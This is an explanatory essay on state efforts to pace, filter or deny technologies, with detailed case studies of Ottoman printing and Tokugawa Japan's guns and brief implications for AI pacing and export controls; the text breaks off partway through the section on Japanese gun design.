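# How states have tried to slow, filter or deny transformative technologies, and what this implies for AI strategy

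## What it means for a state to slow, filter or deny a technology

States sometimes try to control the spread of a powerful technology. They have done so, or are said to have done so, with printing presses, firearms, machine tools, nuclear materials and, more recently, the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI). Their policies fall into four kinds, which people often confuse.

- *Pacing* is a state's deliberate attempt to make a technology develop or spread more slowly than it otherwise would. In 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, US officials held up the full release of GPT-5.6, a model from the AI company OpenAI.
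- *Selective adoption*, or filtering, means taking some parts or uses of a technology, or of the institutions around it, and refusing others. Chinese officials of the 1860s built arsenals and steamships on Western lines and kept the classical civil-service examinations.
- *Technology denial* means keeping a technology from another state, usually by export controls. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist states through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom.
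- *Restraint* is a state's decision not to build or use a technology that it could have. Sweden worked towards a nuclear weapon after 1945 and then gave up the attempt.

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when companies in a given jurisdiction develop AI systems above a set level of capability. This definition covers only the development of new systems. States can also slow the spread of technologies that foreigners invented long ago, and most of the older cases are of this kind.

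These kinds of policy overlap in practice. According to Fortune, the AI company Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, which are a tool of denial but in this case held back a product at home. Conversely, Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. The distinctions still matter because each kind of policy has its own test of success. Pacing works if the technology comes later than it otherwise would have, and denial works if the rival ends up less capable. Filtering fails if the unwanted part gets in or if the wanted part doesn't work without it.

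Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, give the economic case for slowing a useful technology. In their model, society learns about a technology both as firms scale it up and by waiting, since some side effects appear only with time. Scaling up is irreversible, so learning by doing risks locking in something harmful, while waiting postpones the gains. The firm in charge bears too little of the harm or takes too much of the benefit, so its preferred speed differs from society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator who does not know what the firm knows, or exactly what it wants, gets the best worst-case result from an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. In an extension, they consider how delay also gives governments time to write rules and researchers time to find remedies.

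This model has one regulator and one firm, but real states have rivals, which changes their calculations. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between a full pause and flat-out racing. Faster progress on safety, greater hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. But there is still an equilibrium in which both firms race, even when safety research moves almost as fast as development can. States face a similar problem, because one that slows down alone risks falling behind. For this reason, *The Closing Window* (2026), on governments' ability to restrain AI, ties lasting restraint to international verification.

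### Invention, arrival and use

A policy can act on a technology when someone invents it, when it first arrives in a country, or when people there decide how much to use it. Popular history is mostly about invention, and the historian David Edgerton argues in *Creole technologies and global histories* that this badly distorts the picture. The German army of the Second World War, known for its tanks, had 590,000 horses in 1939 and 1.2 million at the beginning of 1945.

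A technology can also arrive in a country without being widely used. The economists Comin and Mestieri (2014) point out in *Technology Diffusion* that a record of whether a technology is present in a country does not measure how much people use it. A firm counts as an adopter whether one worker has the new machine or everyone does. They cite a study of cotton mills around 1910 in which how intensively mills used spindles and looms accounted for most of the difference in productivity between countries.

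To separate the two, they start from the fact that when one plots the use of a technology over time, the curves for different countries have much the same shape. A simplified version is

$$y = \beta_1 + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 \ln(t - \tau - D)$$

Here $y$ is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use in year $t$, and $\tau$ is the year of its invention. $D$ is the *adoption lag*, the number of years from invention to arrival in the country. $\beta_1$ sets the height of the country's curve and so reflects *intensity of use*, while $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ are the same for every country. A longer lag moves the curve to the right, and lower intensity moves it down. We can tell the two apart because a country that has only just begun adopting is still on the steep, bending part of the curve. The full model also adjusts for income, since richer countries buy more of most things.

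Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, fitted diffusion curves to 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. The average adoption lag was 42 years, ranging from 130 for mechanised spindles to 6 for the internet. Lags have shrunk faster outside the West than within it, so poor countries now get new technologies nearly as soon as rich ones. But the average country used a given technology about 47 per cent as intensively as Western countries did, and this gap is wider for recent inventions than for old ones. The arrival dates of personal computers differ between countries by a standard deviation of only two years, compared with 65 for steam and motor ships, yet the average country uses computers a little over half as intensively as the West.

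Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in how late countries adopted technologies and how intensively they used them would alone produce about three quarters of the increase in this gap. Their estimates depend on a model that gave plausible and precise adoption lags for only 65 per cent of the country-technology pairs. The estimates also do not explain why use diverged.

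A technology may be present but little used for many reasons. Local prices or taxes may make it too expensive. The roads that trucks need may not exist, and buyers may be unable to get bank loans. Newcomers with a new use for the technology may be shut out of the market, sometimes because an established trade has persuaded the government to exclude them. This last reason matters most here because a state can limit a technology's use for generations without banning it.

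AI use is already uneven across countries. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), estimates of the share of working-age people who use AI tools range from over 50 per cent in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore to under 10 per cent in many lower-income countries. Income explains only part of this variation. Within Europe, *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) relates the uptake of generative AI at work to how digital a country's workplaces already were, and then to how much training employers provide. A government could try to speed up or slow down the use of AI by acting on either, without changing or restricting the models themselves.

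### Getting a technology and being able to work it

*Absorption* is a country's ability to use, repair, copy and improve a technology that it obtained from abroad. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) contains a compact way of writing down its effect, for a country that imports its AI:

$$\dot{A} = \rho \, T \, (\tilde{A} - A)$$

$A$ is the effectiveness of the technology in the importing country, $\tilde{A}$ is the world frontier, $\rho$ is the speed of diffusion, and $T$ is either openness to trade and investment or absorptive capacity. Each year the country closes some fraction of its gap to the frontier. If the frontier advances by a fixed amount each year, the country ends up a constant distance behind, and halving $T$ doubles that distance.

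Export controls that only lower $T$ therefore leave a rival further behind while they last, but do not stop its progress. Foreign controls and weak domestic skills both lower $T$, so the size of the gap alone is not enough to tell which is responsible.

Cuba shows what can happen when a country depends on others to keep its machines running. From the early 1960s it mechanised its farms with Soviet and east European equipment and supplies. After the Soviet bloc collapsed in 1989, Edgerton writes, the government turned to breeding and training oxen. Their number rose from 163,000 in 1990 to 380,000 in the late 1990s, and they replaced 40,000 tractors.

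One route to absorption is *codification*, which means writing technical knowledge down in a language local producers can read. A mill owner with a translated manual can at least try to fix the loom, but one without it has to send for a foreigner.

Denial is also difficult because many technologies are *dual-use*, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses, and a state must separate the uses it wants to block from those it wants to allow. A uranium enrichment plant, for example, can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. AI is dual-use too. Companies train and run AI models with *compute*, the processing power supplied by specialised chips, and a state can try to stop those chips at a border because they are physical objects. But a government has little hope of recalling an *open-weight model* after release, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters.

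### Four questions to ask of any restriction

A claim that some state slowed, filtered or denied a technology is really several claims, and they can fail separately.

1. Was the restriction real, and did anyone enforce it?
2. Did use or capability fall, or lag behind that of comparable countries?
3. Did the policy cause this, or would it have happened anyway?
4. What did the policy cost, who paid, and how long did it last?

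The text of an order is evidence that a restriction was real. Signs that officials acted on the order, such as confiscations, refused licences, prosecutions and smugglers' prices, are stronger evidence. A traveller's remark that the ruler forbids something is much weaker. These differences matter because historians dispute what the rulers ordered in the two most cited cases, Ottoman printing and Japanese firearms.

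Comin and Mestieri (2014) describe a measure for comparing countries called the *usage lag*, the number of years since the United States last had a country's current level of use. Uruguay in 1990 produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain's lag in personal computers in 2002 was 13 years. Usage lags track income closely, and a country that is behind in one technology tends to be behind in the others. So a forty-year lag in a restricted technology is little evidence that the restriction slowed adoption if the country was forty years behind in everything. It is more informative to compare the country with others of similar wealth, or the restricted technology with ones that the same state left alone.

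Nobody can observe the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without a policy, so it is hard to tell whether the policy caused the lag. There may have been no demand, or the technology may have been too expensive. The research group AI Impacts has tried to screen out such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which counts a case only if some actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology and passed it up because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. This is stricter than restraint as defined above, since a state that forgoes a weapon for fear of retaliation would not qualify. The test is still difficult to apply. The cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* include nuclear power, where the forgone benefits look enormous, but many of them would have been improvements in public health that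 power companies could not charge for. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* identifies this uncertainty about who stood to gain as the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show real resistance to temptation.

There is also a *selection problem*, because the cases we know about are not a fair sample. A restriction that failed within five years leaves little trace, because the technology spread and people forgot that a minister had opposed it. Technologies that flopped can also end up on lists of things that humanity chose to decline. The catalogue of restraint that the legal scholar Matthijs Maas published on Verfassungsblog in 2022, for instance, includes the electric cars of the 1900s, whose decline may owe more to poor batteries than to anyone's preferences. Both errors make restriction look more effective than it was. A third makes it look less effective, since a weapon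 that a government quietly dropped at the planning stage may never reach the history books. As Edgerton complains, historians have mostly studied the early years of technologies that later became important. A fairer method would begin with all the restrictions that states attempted, whether or not they succeeded, but no such list exists for most periods.

The losses from restricting a technology are easy to underestimate because, as AI Impacts points out, modern regulators take the blame when they approve something that goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well, and hardly anyone holds them to account for blocking something good. The people who would have benefited may never know it. The losses can also grow over time. Producers usually learn to make a thing more cheaply as they make more of it, so limiting its use now slows later improvement, as AI Impacts argues happened with nuclear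 power plants after about 1970.

How long a restriction has to last depends on its purpose. A ten-year delay is enough for a government that needed ten years to prepare, but not for one that wanted to keep the technology out permanently. Governments also lose interest, or change their minds as the technology advances. Koh and Sanguanmoo account for this in their model by identifying policies that a regulator would still want to follow later without a binding commitment. Among the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit meets this condition.

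## Printing in the Ottoman Empire, 1480s to 1830s

Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Germany by about 1450, but nobody opened a press for Turkish books in Istanbul, the Ottoman capital, until the 1720s. Turkish was then written in Arabic script. Many histories say that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in that script by a decree of 1485, that his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515 with death as the penalty, and that this caused the delay. If this were true, it would be one of the longest and most effective attempts by any state to keep out a civilian technology.

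### Where the story of the ban comes from

Nobody has found the decrees of 1483 and 1515 in which Bayezid and Selim supposedly forbade the Turks printed books on pain of death. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, Kathryn Schwartz (2017) traced the claim back from one writer to another. According to a tribute by her former teacher Ann Blair (2023), the earliest source she found was a French book of 1584 by the priest and traveller André Thevet, who gave no evidence. Thevet had visited the Near East but knew no Arabic, and the man who really wrote one of his travel books sued him for taking the credit.

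An official of the French royal library repeated the story in the late eighteenth century, citing manuscript notes that nobody can now identify. In the twentieth century, the historian Bernard Lewis gave it more credibility by repeating it. Blair adds that the story suited many of the people who passed it on, since Europeans liked to portray the East as backward and Ottoman reformers could blame religion for holding the country back.

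Two early decrees on printing survive, and neither is a ban. In 1588 Murad III ordered his officials to protect two European merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, after people had seized their goods. In 1727 Ahmed III authorised a press. Count Marsigli, an Italian soldier who had been a prisoner of the Ottomans and spoke their language, wrote that the Turks did not print their books, but not because of any prohibition. Schwartz concluded, in a passage that the blog Marginal Revolution (2023) quotes, that the sources "do not support the notion that the sultans banned printing". She also objected to asking why the Ottomans did not print, because the question treats Europe's history as the norm.

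The lack of surviving decrees doesn't prove that none were issued. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) describes how a Turkish scholar claimed in 1911 that Bayezid's edict existed, and how another replied in 1916 that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553. The reply discredits the claim, but it also means that a real edict from 1485 would probably be missing too.

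Officials could also have stopped people from printing even if no sultan had issued a decree, and there is some evidence that they did. Sabev (2025) collects several reports of this in *The Müteferrika Press*. The French naturalist Pierre Belon, who was in Istanbul in the 1540s, wrote that Jewish printers there could not use Arabic type, and a Czech traveller later wrote the same. In 1634 a Jewish book collector planned a book in Hebrew, Arabic and Latin, but had to put the Arabic into Hebrew letters because "the Turks do not want" Arabic type. Pearse (2009) argues from other sources in *Printing banned by Islam?* that there was a ban in practice, whatever its legal form.

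The collector's letter is better evidence than Thevet's story, because he was explaining a constraint on his own work. But both reports concern non-Muslim printers, and the historian John-Paul Ghobrial has suggested that the tale of a general ban grew out of a narrower restriction on them. Even that restriction did not prevent all printing in Arabic script. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) presents poll-tax receipts that someone block-printed in Arabic script in the 1690s, either for the government or to forge its receipts. From 1706 to 1711, a Christian bishop in Ottoman Aleppo printed religious books in Arabic type.

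### The presses that did exist

David and Samuel ben Nahmias, Jewish refugees from Spain, set up a press in Istanbul in 1493. An Armenian press followed in 1567 and a Greek one in 1627. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* puts the number of Hebrew titles printed in the city before the nineteenth century at about eight hundred. Sabev knows of no document showing that these printers needed the sultan's permission. But the authorities did intervene in religious quarrels. The janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, destroyed the Greek press in 1628 after Jesuit missionaries complained about it. In 1701 officials closed an Armenian press for spreading Catholic propaganda but left the other Armenian presses alone.

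Printing was present in the capital for more than two centuries before Muslims there ran a press of their own. İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam from Transylvania who served at court, founded that press with Said Efendi, who had been to Paris with an Ottoman embassy in 1720–21. It was a private venture with strong government support. In 1726 Müteferrika wrote a treatise on the benefits of printing, and the empire's chief religious authority, the *şeyhülislam*, then issued a legal opinion in favour of it.

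Ahmed III's decree allowed dictionaries and books on history, medicine, astronomy, geography and logic. It excluded Islamic law, commentary on the Qur'an, the traditions of the Prophet and theology. Three judges and the head of a dervish lodge were to oversee the proofreading. The state thus adopted printing selectively, by subject, and left the copying of religious texts to the scribes.

The first book from Müteferrika's press, an Arabic–Turkish dictionary, came out in 1729. Sabev counts sixteen publications. İstanbul Tarihi counts seventeen, totalling 12,500 copies, an average of a little over 700 each. Accounts date Müteferrika's death between 1745 and 1747, and an inventory of his estate from April 1747 includes unsold copies of his books.

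Two former judges took over the press, reprinted the dictionary and then stopped. In the 1780s an official named Raşid Efendi bought the equipment and lost money on two court chronicles and a grammar. He printed three more books, on military engineering, only after the state agreed to pay. Coşgel and colleagues put total output from Müteferrika's first book to the end of the century at 33 books.

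The state itself then began printing in 1797, with a press at its military engineering school. The government lifted the exclusion of Islamic subjects in 1802, and opponents of the sultan's military reforms wrecked the press in 1808. Printing grew after 1831, when the government set up a press for its first official newspaper. Six new presses opened in the following decade and published 278 books, and thirteen more opened in the decade after that. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* likewise dates the real beginning of Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire to the nineteenth century. An officially approved printed Qur'an did not appear until 1874.

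### Why a ruler might take guns and refuse print

The Ottomans were slow to adopt printing but not guns, so suspicion of foreign inventions doesn't explain the delay. They encountered firearms in the 1380s, the janissaries were using them within a few decades, and most janissaries carried them by the mid-sixteenth century. Coşgel and colleagues built a model to explain the difference.

The ruler in this model wants revenue, which he takes as a share of what society produces. He loses part of every tax to evasion, corruption and the cost of collection. He loses less when people accept his right to rule or fear his soldiers, so he depends on religious scholars and local notables to supply loyalty and on the army to supply force. A new technology can therefore affect his revenue by changing how much there is to tax or how much of it he can collect.

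Let $\theta$ be the extent to which the ruler lets people use the technology. It runs from 1 (no use) to $\theta^*$ (the most productive use). Output is $S_0\theta$, so it rises with use. The share that the ruler collects is $\beta_0 e^{\gamma\theta}$, where $\gamma$ is positive if the technology strengthens his hold on taxpayers and negative if it weakens it. His revenue is output times share:

$$R(\theta) = \beta_0 S_0\,\theta\,e^{\gamma\theta}$$

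The slope of this curve is $\beta_0 S_0 e^{\gamma\theta}(1+\gamma\theta)$, which has the same sign as $1+\gamma\theta$. So the ruler's best policy depends on $\gamma$:

- If $\gamma > -1/\theta^*$, revenue rises all the way to $\theta^*$ and he allows the technology freely. This can hold even when the technology does him a little political harm.
- If $-1 < \gamma < -1/\theta^*$, revenue peaks at $\theta = -1/\gamma$. He allows use up to that point and forbids the rest.
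- If $\gamma < -1$, any use at all lowers his revenue, and he bans it.

Suppose, for example, that printing could double output ($\theta^* = 2$) and that $\gamma = -0.8$. The ruler does best by stopping at $\theta = 1.25$. Society then gets only a quarter of the possible gain, but he collects about 14 per cent more than he would if he allowed everything.

Enforcement also costs money, which makes restrictions less attractive. Coşgel and colleagues argue that banning a typeface was cheaper than policing individual titles, and that this is why the sultans let Jews and Armenians print in their own alphabets.

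Guns increased the ruler's revenue because conquest brought more land to tax and better-armed soldiers could collect more from it. According to registers from 1603–04, almost two thirds of the men who had bought the right to collect taxes came from the military. Even so, the government was slower to arm the provincial cavalry, partly because early firearms suited horsemen poorly and partly because it wanted to control the spread of weapons in the countryside.

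On this account, printing would have weakened the religious scholars by letting people learn from cheap books without them. The scholars taught face to face, and a student earned the authority to pass on a text by reading it aloud to a teacher and showing that he understood it. The danger was real, since Protestant reformers in Europe used printed pamphlets and pictures against the Church even though few people could read. European rulers had less to fear from printing because they had relied less on the Church for their authority since the late thirteenth century. Western Europe had more than 110 presses by 1480.

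Coşgel and colleagues trace Ahmed III's decision to allow printing to changes in the seventeenth century. The religious hierarchy became a closed elite, in which five families supplied 12 of the 42 chief jurists, and it lost standing with ordinary believers. Meanwhile, provincial notables took over more tax collection and local government. Their influence did not depend on controlling knowledge, so a sultan who relied on them had less to lose from print.

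All this fits the dates, but nobody has measured $\gamma$. Coşgel and colleagues infer it from the history they want to explain. The religious scholars' conduct also fits the model poorly. Başaran's *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (2023) shows that scholars corrected proofs for Müteferrika and revived the press after his death. Coşgel and colleagues could answer that the 1727 terms protected the religious texts that scholars cared about most, but a sultan could have offered the same terms in 1527. They say a sultan could not have done so, because any printing in Turkish would have undermined oral teaching. Yet the scholars of 1727 accepted printing in Turkish on those terms.

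### Weak demand, difficult type and the scribes

Weak demand is a simpler explanation, and poor sales are the best evidence for it. The French scholar Antoine Galland, who was in Istanbul in 1672–73, saw a bookseller who had long been unable to sell a copy of Avicenna's *Canon of Medicine* printed in Rome, though it was beautifully made and much cheaper than a manuscript. The Roman press that made it still had 810 copies in an eighteenth-century inventory, along with 1,967 of an Arabic edition of Euclid. Historians put Ottoman literacy at only 2 or 3 per cent around 1800, and readers could also use libraries and a large trade in second-hand manuscripts.

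Coşgel and colleagues reply that there must have been enough buyers, above all for the Qur'an, to support some kind of printing industry, and that printing did well once the government relaxed its rules. They blame the slow eighteenth century on Müteferrika's monopoly and the exclusion of religious books. Galland's bookseller was offering a medical textbook, which is a poor test of demand for scripture, but only 22 per cent of the books from the new presses of the 1830s were religious. Part of the change by then was that the state wanted schoolbooks and a newspaper. Weak demand explains the 70 years after 1727 better than the legitimacy model does, because secular printing was legal in those years and hardly anyone took it up.

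Arabic type was an obstacle to printing, but not a decisive one. The letters join and change shape with their position in a word, so a printer needs many more pieces of type than for Latin script. Said Efendi's first attempt to cast them failed, and the partners had to have 200 to 250 kilograms of type made in the Netherlands. But Italian printers had produced a book in Arabic type by 1514, and the bishop in Aleppo also printed in it.

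Printing threatened the scribes' livelihood, and Marsigli wrote that the Turks themselves gave this as their reason for turning down Christians and Jews who wanted to start a press. His figure of 90,000 copyists is hard to believe for Istanbul alone, where İstanbul Tarihi puts the number at 6,000. According to an Austrian account of 1747, scribes and scholars defeated a similar plan under Mehmed IV (r. 1648–1687). Yet the scribes' guild of Paris held up printing for only 20 years. Scribes could delay a press for centuries only if the ruler kept taking their side, and the legitimacy model offers one reason he might have.

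### How much survives without a ban

Coşgel and colleagues acknowledge that the edict of 1485 is doubtful but argue that some severe restriction existed anyway. Their main evidence is the 1727 decree, in which Ahmed III wrote that printing would be "unveiled like a bride and will not again be hidden". They read this as the lifting of a ban, but the decree does not mention an earlier one. Ahmed justified the press by citing the books Muslims had lost in the Mongol invasions and in Spain, and the carelessness of copyists. Müteferrika wrote that statesmen had often thought of setting up a press but had lacked anyone who knew the craft. He was seeking the sultan's favour, however, so he may have avoided mentioning a ban out of tact.

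The model applies only if the ruler would have refused permission to print, with or without a written decree. The absence of Muslim printing could mean that $\gamma$ was below −1, making print too dangerous to allow. It could equally mean that $\theta^*$ was barely above 1, so there was little to gain and nobody asked for permission. Only records of refused applicants could distinguish the two. The accounts of Marsigli and the Austrian are second-hand, and İstanbul Tarihi considers it impossible to verify the more dramatic stories, in which officials threw printing equipment into the sea or executed a convert who wanted to import a press.

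The legitimacy model is best supported from 1727 to 1802, when a documented rule kept print away from exactly the books on which the scholars' authority rested. For the two centuries before that, the evidence supports at most a limit on who could use Arabic type. The economic loss from restricting print is even harder to estimate. Economic historians have found that European countries that produced more books per person later grew faster, but the Ottoman loss depends on how many books the empire's subjects would have bought, and the presses in Rome and Istanbul that tried to sell to them were left with unsold stock.

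## Guns and foreign contact in Tokugawa Japan, 1588 to 1853

The popular story that Japan gave up guns is mostly wrong. In that story, which both sides of the American gun-control debate repeat, the Japanese put away their many firearms in the seventeenth century and went back to the sword for more than 200 years. Japan's rulers did, however, shut out nearly all foreigners and forbid Japanese people to travel abroad in the same period, and those rules held until an American squadron arrived in 1853.

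The Tokugawa family ran the shogunate, Japan's military government, from 1603 to 1868. The shogun governed his own large territories directly. About 250 lords, called daimyo, governed the rest as separate domains, each with its own army, taxes and stock of guns. Many of the lords' families had fought against the first Tokugawa shogun, so the shogunate worried about the lords' guns at least as much as about the peasants'.

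### How guns arrived and spread

Guns are traditionally said to have reached Japan in 1543, when a storm drove a ship carrying Portuguese traders to the small island of Tanegashima. According to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a short history from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), the island's lord bought two of their matchlock muskets and ordered a swordsmith to copy them. (A matchlock fires when the trigger lowers a smouldering cord into a pan of powder.) Simpler handguns from elsewhere in Asia had arrived earlier, but smiths copied the matchlock, and within a few years the towns of Sakai and Kunitomo were making it.

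Japan was in the middle of a long civil war, and warlords bought guns by the hundred. The Date family, later lords of Sendai, sent 100 gunners, 100 spearmen and 50 archers to the invasion of Korea in 1592. In 1600 they raised 1,200 gunners and 850 spearmen for the Sekigahara campaign, which brought the Tokugawa to power.

In Japan, strong regional government came before guns. In Europe the two grew up together, so historians can't easily tell which caused which. *Guns and Government* (Morillo 1995) used Japan as a check, because developed guns reached it at a known date. From the late fifteenth century, Japanese warlords were surveying land, paying soldiers in cash or rice and gathering them in castle towns. Morillo argues that massed infantry depended on a ruler who could afford to keep men together and drill them, and that guns were then added to armies that were already changing. The same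 administrative habits probably helped later lords to count and license guns village by village.

### Noel Perrin and his critics

In 1979 Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun: Japan's Reversion to the Sword, 1543–1879* that the Japanese stopped using guns for over 200 years after 1637. A favorable review in Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Perrin wrote that the change was slow and needed no official ban, and that it happened partly because the Japanese found swordplay more beautiful than shooting.

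Perrin's book may have appealed to readers who hoped that the world could do the same with nuclear weapons. Since then, campaigners for gun control have attributed Japan's low rate of gun deaths to a centuries-old policy. Opponents such as David Kopel, an American gun-rights advocate, have replied that carrying out the policy took a dictatorship on an isolated island. Both sides rely on Perrin. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) contrasts this literature with the findings of Japanese historians, who have been working through the archives since the 1980s and reject Perrin's book for its lack of evidence.

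"Giving up the gun" could mean that few people still owned guns, that smiths stopped making them, or that the design stopped improving. The evidence on these claims differs so much that they are best considered separately.

### What the Sword Hunt took

Accounts of Japanese disarmament usually start with the Sword Hunt of 1588. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord who completed the unification of Japan, ordered it fifteen years before the Tokugawa shogunate began. The order's first article required peasants to hand over swords, short swords, bows, spears, firearms and any other weapons, but the second mentioned only swords and short swords, and officials mainly collected these. One surviving tally, from Kaga province, lists 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears, but no guns.

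In Enomoto's reading of the Japanese scholarship, the purpose was largely to distinguish warriors from everyone else. People recognised a warrior by the two swords in his belt, so Hideyoshi restricted who could wear them. Other orders of the time let peasants keep guns to shoot boar, deer, bears and other pests. Hideyoshi banned firing guns in three areas near his castle, but he did not ban owning them.

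Enforcement was uneven even for swords. In 1633 the lord of Kumamoto, in the south-west, required ordinary peasants to wear short swords and village headmen to wear both long and short ones, and punished those who did not.

### Guns in the villages

Counts of peasants' guns survive from the 1630s, just when Perrin thought the gun was disappearing, down to the last years of the shogunate. Enomoto collects these:

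| Place | Year | Guns held by peasants | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of Kumamoto domain | 1634 | 1,630 | |
| Parts of Kumamoto domain | 1641 | 2,173 | |
| Matsumoto domain | 1687 | over 1,000 | 200 held by the domain's warriors |
| Villages on Shiiba mountain | 1745 | 436 | 955 households |
| Villages on Shiiba mountain | 1836 | 586 | |
| Mibu domain | 1863 | 158 | 80 that the lord had to keep ready for war in 1633 |

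These places are not a random sample. Shiiba is in the mountains, where people hunted for a living, and a town or a rice-growing plain would have had fewer guns. But such villages did have guns, and in Matsumoto the peasants had five times as many as the warriors did.

The rising of 1637–38 at Shimabara and Amakusa, in the far west, is also evidence against Perrin's date. An estimated 14,000 peasants took up arms, and the authorities needed about 120,000 men, with cannon, to defeat them. Enomoto suggests that peasants who regularly shot at pests had become good marksmen. Afterwards the local lord confiscated 324 guns and 1,450 swords from the few surviving rebels in his territory. The shogunate then dismissed him for failing to prevent the rising, and in 1639 his successor returned the weapons to the villagers. A government trying to rid the countryside of guns would hardly have allowed this,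 especially in an area that had just rebelled.

The authorities licensed guns. Peasants' guns nominally belonged to the domain, which kept detailed registers of them, while the village looked after them from day to day. A village had to report to the domain when it wanted to repair or replace one. Enomoto cites a man who asked to keep using his gun for another year, but the village judged him selfish and passed the gun to someone it trusted more. Another village sealed up a gun that nobody needed any more, so that nobody could fire it.

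The historian David Howell, one of Perrin's critics outside Japan, describes these guns as farm tools. Villagers used them to frighten or kill the animals that ate their crops, and licences distinguished guns for scaring animals from guns for hunting. A third kind, for self-defence, was rare, and people hardly ever used any of these guns against one another.

Fear of punishment was part of the reason. In 1610 the shogunate forbade peasants to use guns, bows or spears in disputes over land and water, and threatened to wipe out any village that did so. Japanese historians also describe an unwritten understanding between lords and peasants. When villagers protested taxes, they fired guns as signals, but they and the lord's men did not shoot at each other. Lords who broke this rule risked losing their standing with the people they governed, as well as punishment from above.

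Officials could still use licensing to take guns away. The shogun Tsunayoshi (r. 1680–1709) wanted to curb everyday violence and protect animals, and his government extended gun inspections from the region around Edo, now Tokyo, to the whole country. The Matsumoto figure comes from this campaign. Inspectors there counted 1,040 guns, licensed 540 and confiscated 500. In the domain of Owari they licensed 2,780 and confiscated 3,080. The number of guns in some domains may therefore have halved within a few years, a larger fall than Enomoto's figures alone would suggest. But the number did not stay low. Shoguns after 1709 relaxed the rules, and officials encouraged villages to ask for the guns they needed to protect their crops.

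Inspectors never found all the guns. In the late 1830s they discovered unregistered guns in 498 villages around Edo and mostly let the owners register them without punishment. By then landless men and armed gangs were frightening the villages, and according to Howell it was in the 1840s that peasants came to think of their guns as weapons. In the 1860s villages formed armed patrols with the authorities' approval.

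Japan's present gun law has a different origin. In 1945 the Allied occupation forces ordered the government, over its objections, to collect civilian weapons. By the end of March 1946 the police had taken in 384,212 hunting guns, along with many other weapons. Today's law descends directly from the ordinance that followed in June 1946.

### Fewer guns made, then more

Perrin's phrase fits the gunsmiths' order books much better, at least for a time. Sakai, a port next to Osaka, was one of the two main centres of gunmaking. A town record of the orders its smiths received from all over Japan between 1652 and 1694 shows a fall from nearly 3,900 in 1653 to under 500 a year by the 1690s, when 70 to 100 gunsmiths shared them. The historian Yutaka Yabuta, who has studied the smiths' records, grants that these figures justify Perrin's title in *堺の刃物鍛冶と鉄炮鍛冶*, a paper on Sakai's cutlers and gunsmiths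 (藪田, 2023). Kunitomo's business shrank in the same way.

Demand for new guns stayed weak in the early eighteenth century. A memorandum that the guild drew up in 1743 lists orders from 16 of the years between 1708 and 1742, and new guns appear in only four of those years. The rest of the work was repairs. One small domain, Takatori, sent 349 old guns to Sakai in four batches. The list contains no order of fewer than 40 guns, so it probably leaves out small private purchases, but it shows that the lords were mostly paying to maintain guns they already had.

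Later gun orders in Sakai do not fit Perrin's account. The order books of the Inoue family, gunsmiths in the town, cover 1752 to 1871 and show new orders rising from about 30 a year at the start to over 200 by the early 1840s. In 1842 Sakai's 19 gunsmith houses had standing arrangements to supply 239 lords. A count from 1861–63 puts orders across the town at more than 1,500. Orders collapsed from 1865 as Western rifles took over.

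Peasants ordered 147 of the 449 new guns, or about a third, in the Inoue gunsmiths' register for 1752 to 1758. The register, printed in *堺鉄炮鍛冶井上関右衛門家所蔵資料選「メーカーの銃砲史」１* (Yabuta 藪田, 2024), lists the size of each gun and the name and lord of each customer. It also includes 309 guns brought in for repair.

The Inoue family's success may exaggerate the recovery. Hayashi (林, 2024), in *3次元CGによる火縄銃製作の可視化*, a computer reconstruction of how smiths made matchlocks, notes that Sakai's five oldest gunsmith houses declined from the middle of the period while the Inoue workshop grew. Some of its new customers may have come from competitors. But the total for 1861–63, which covers the whole town, is about three times the level of the 1690s.

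### A gun that hardly changed

Perrin's strongest claim is that Japanese gun design stood still. By the early eighteenth century, European soldiers had mostly replaced the matchlock with the flintlock, which makes its own spark instead of needing a burning cord. By the 1840s European armies were replacing flintlocks with percussion locks, which still fire in the rain. Japanese gunners in 1850 were using matchlocks much like those of 1600.

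The Dutch brought flintlocks to Japan as early as 1643, and in 1721 a Dutch captain presented one to the shogun Yoshimune. Scholars and officials examined the guns, but no lord re-equipped his men with them.

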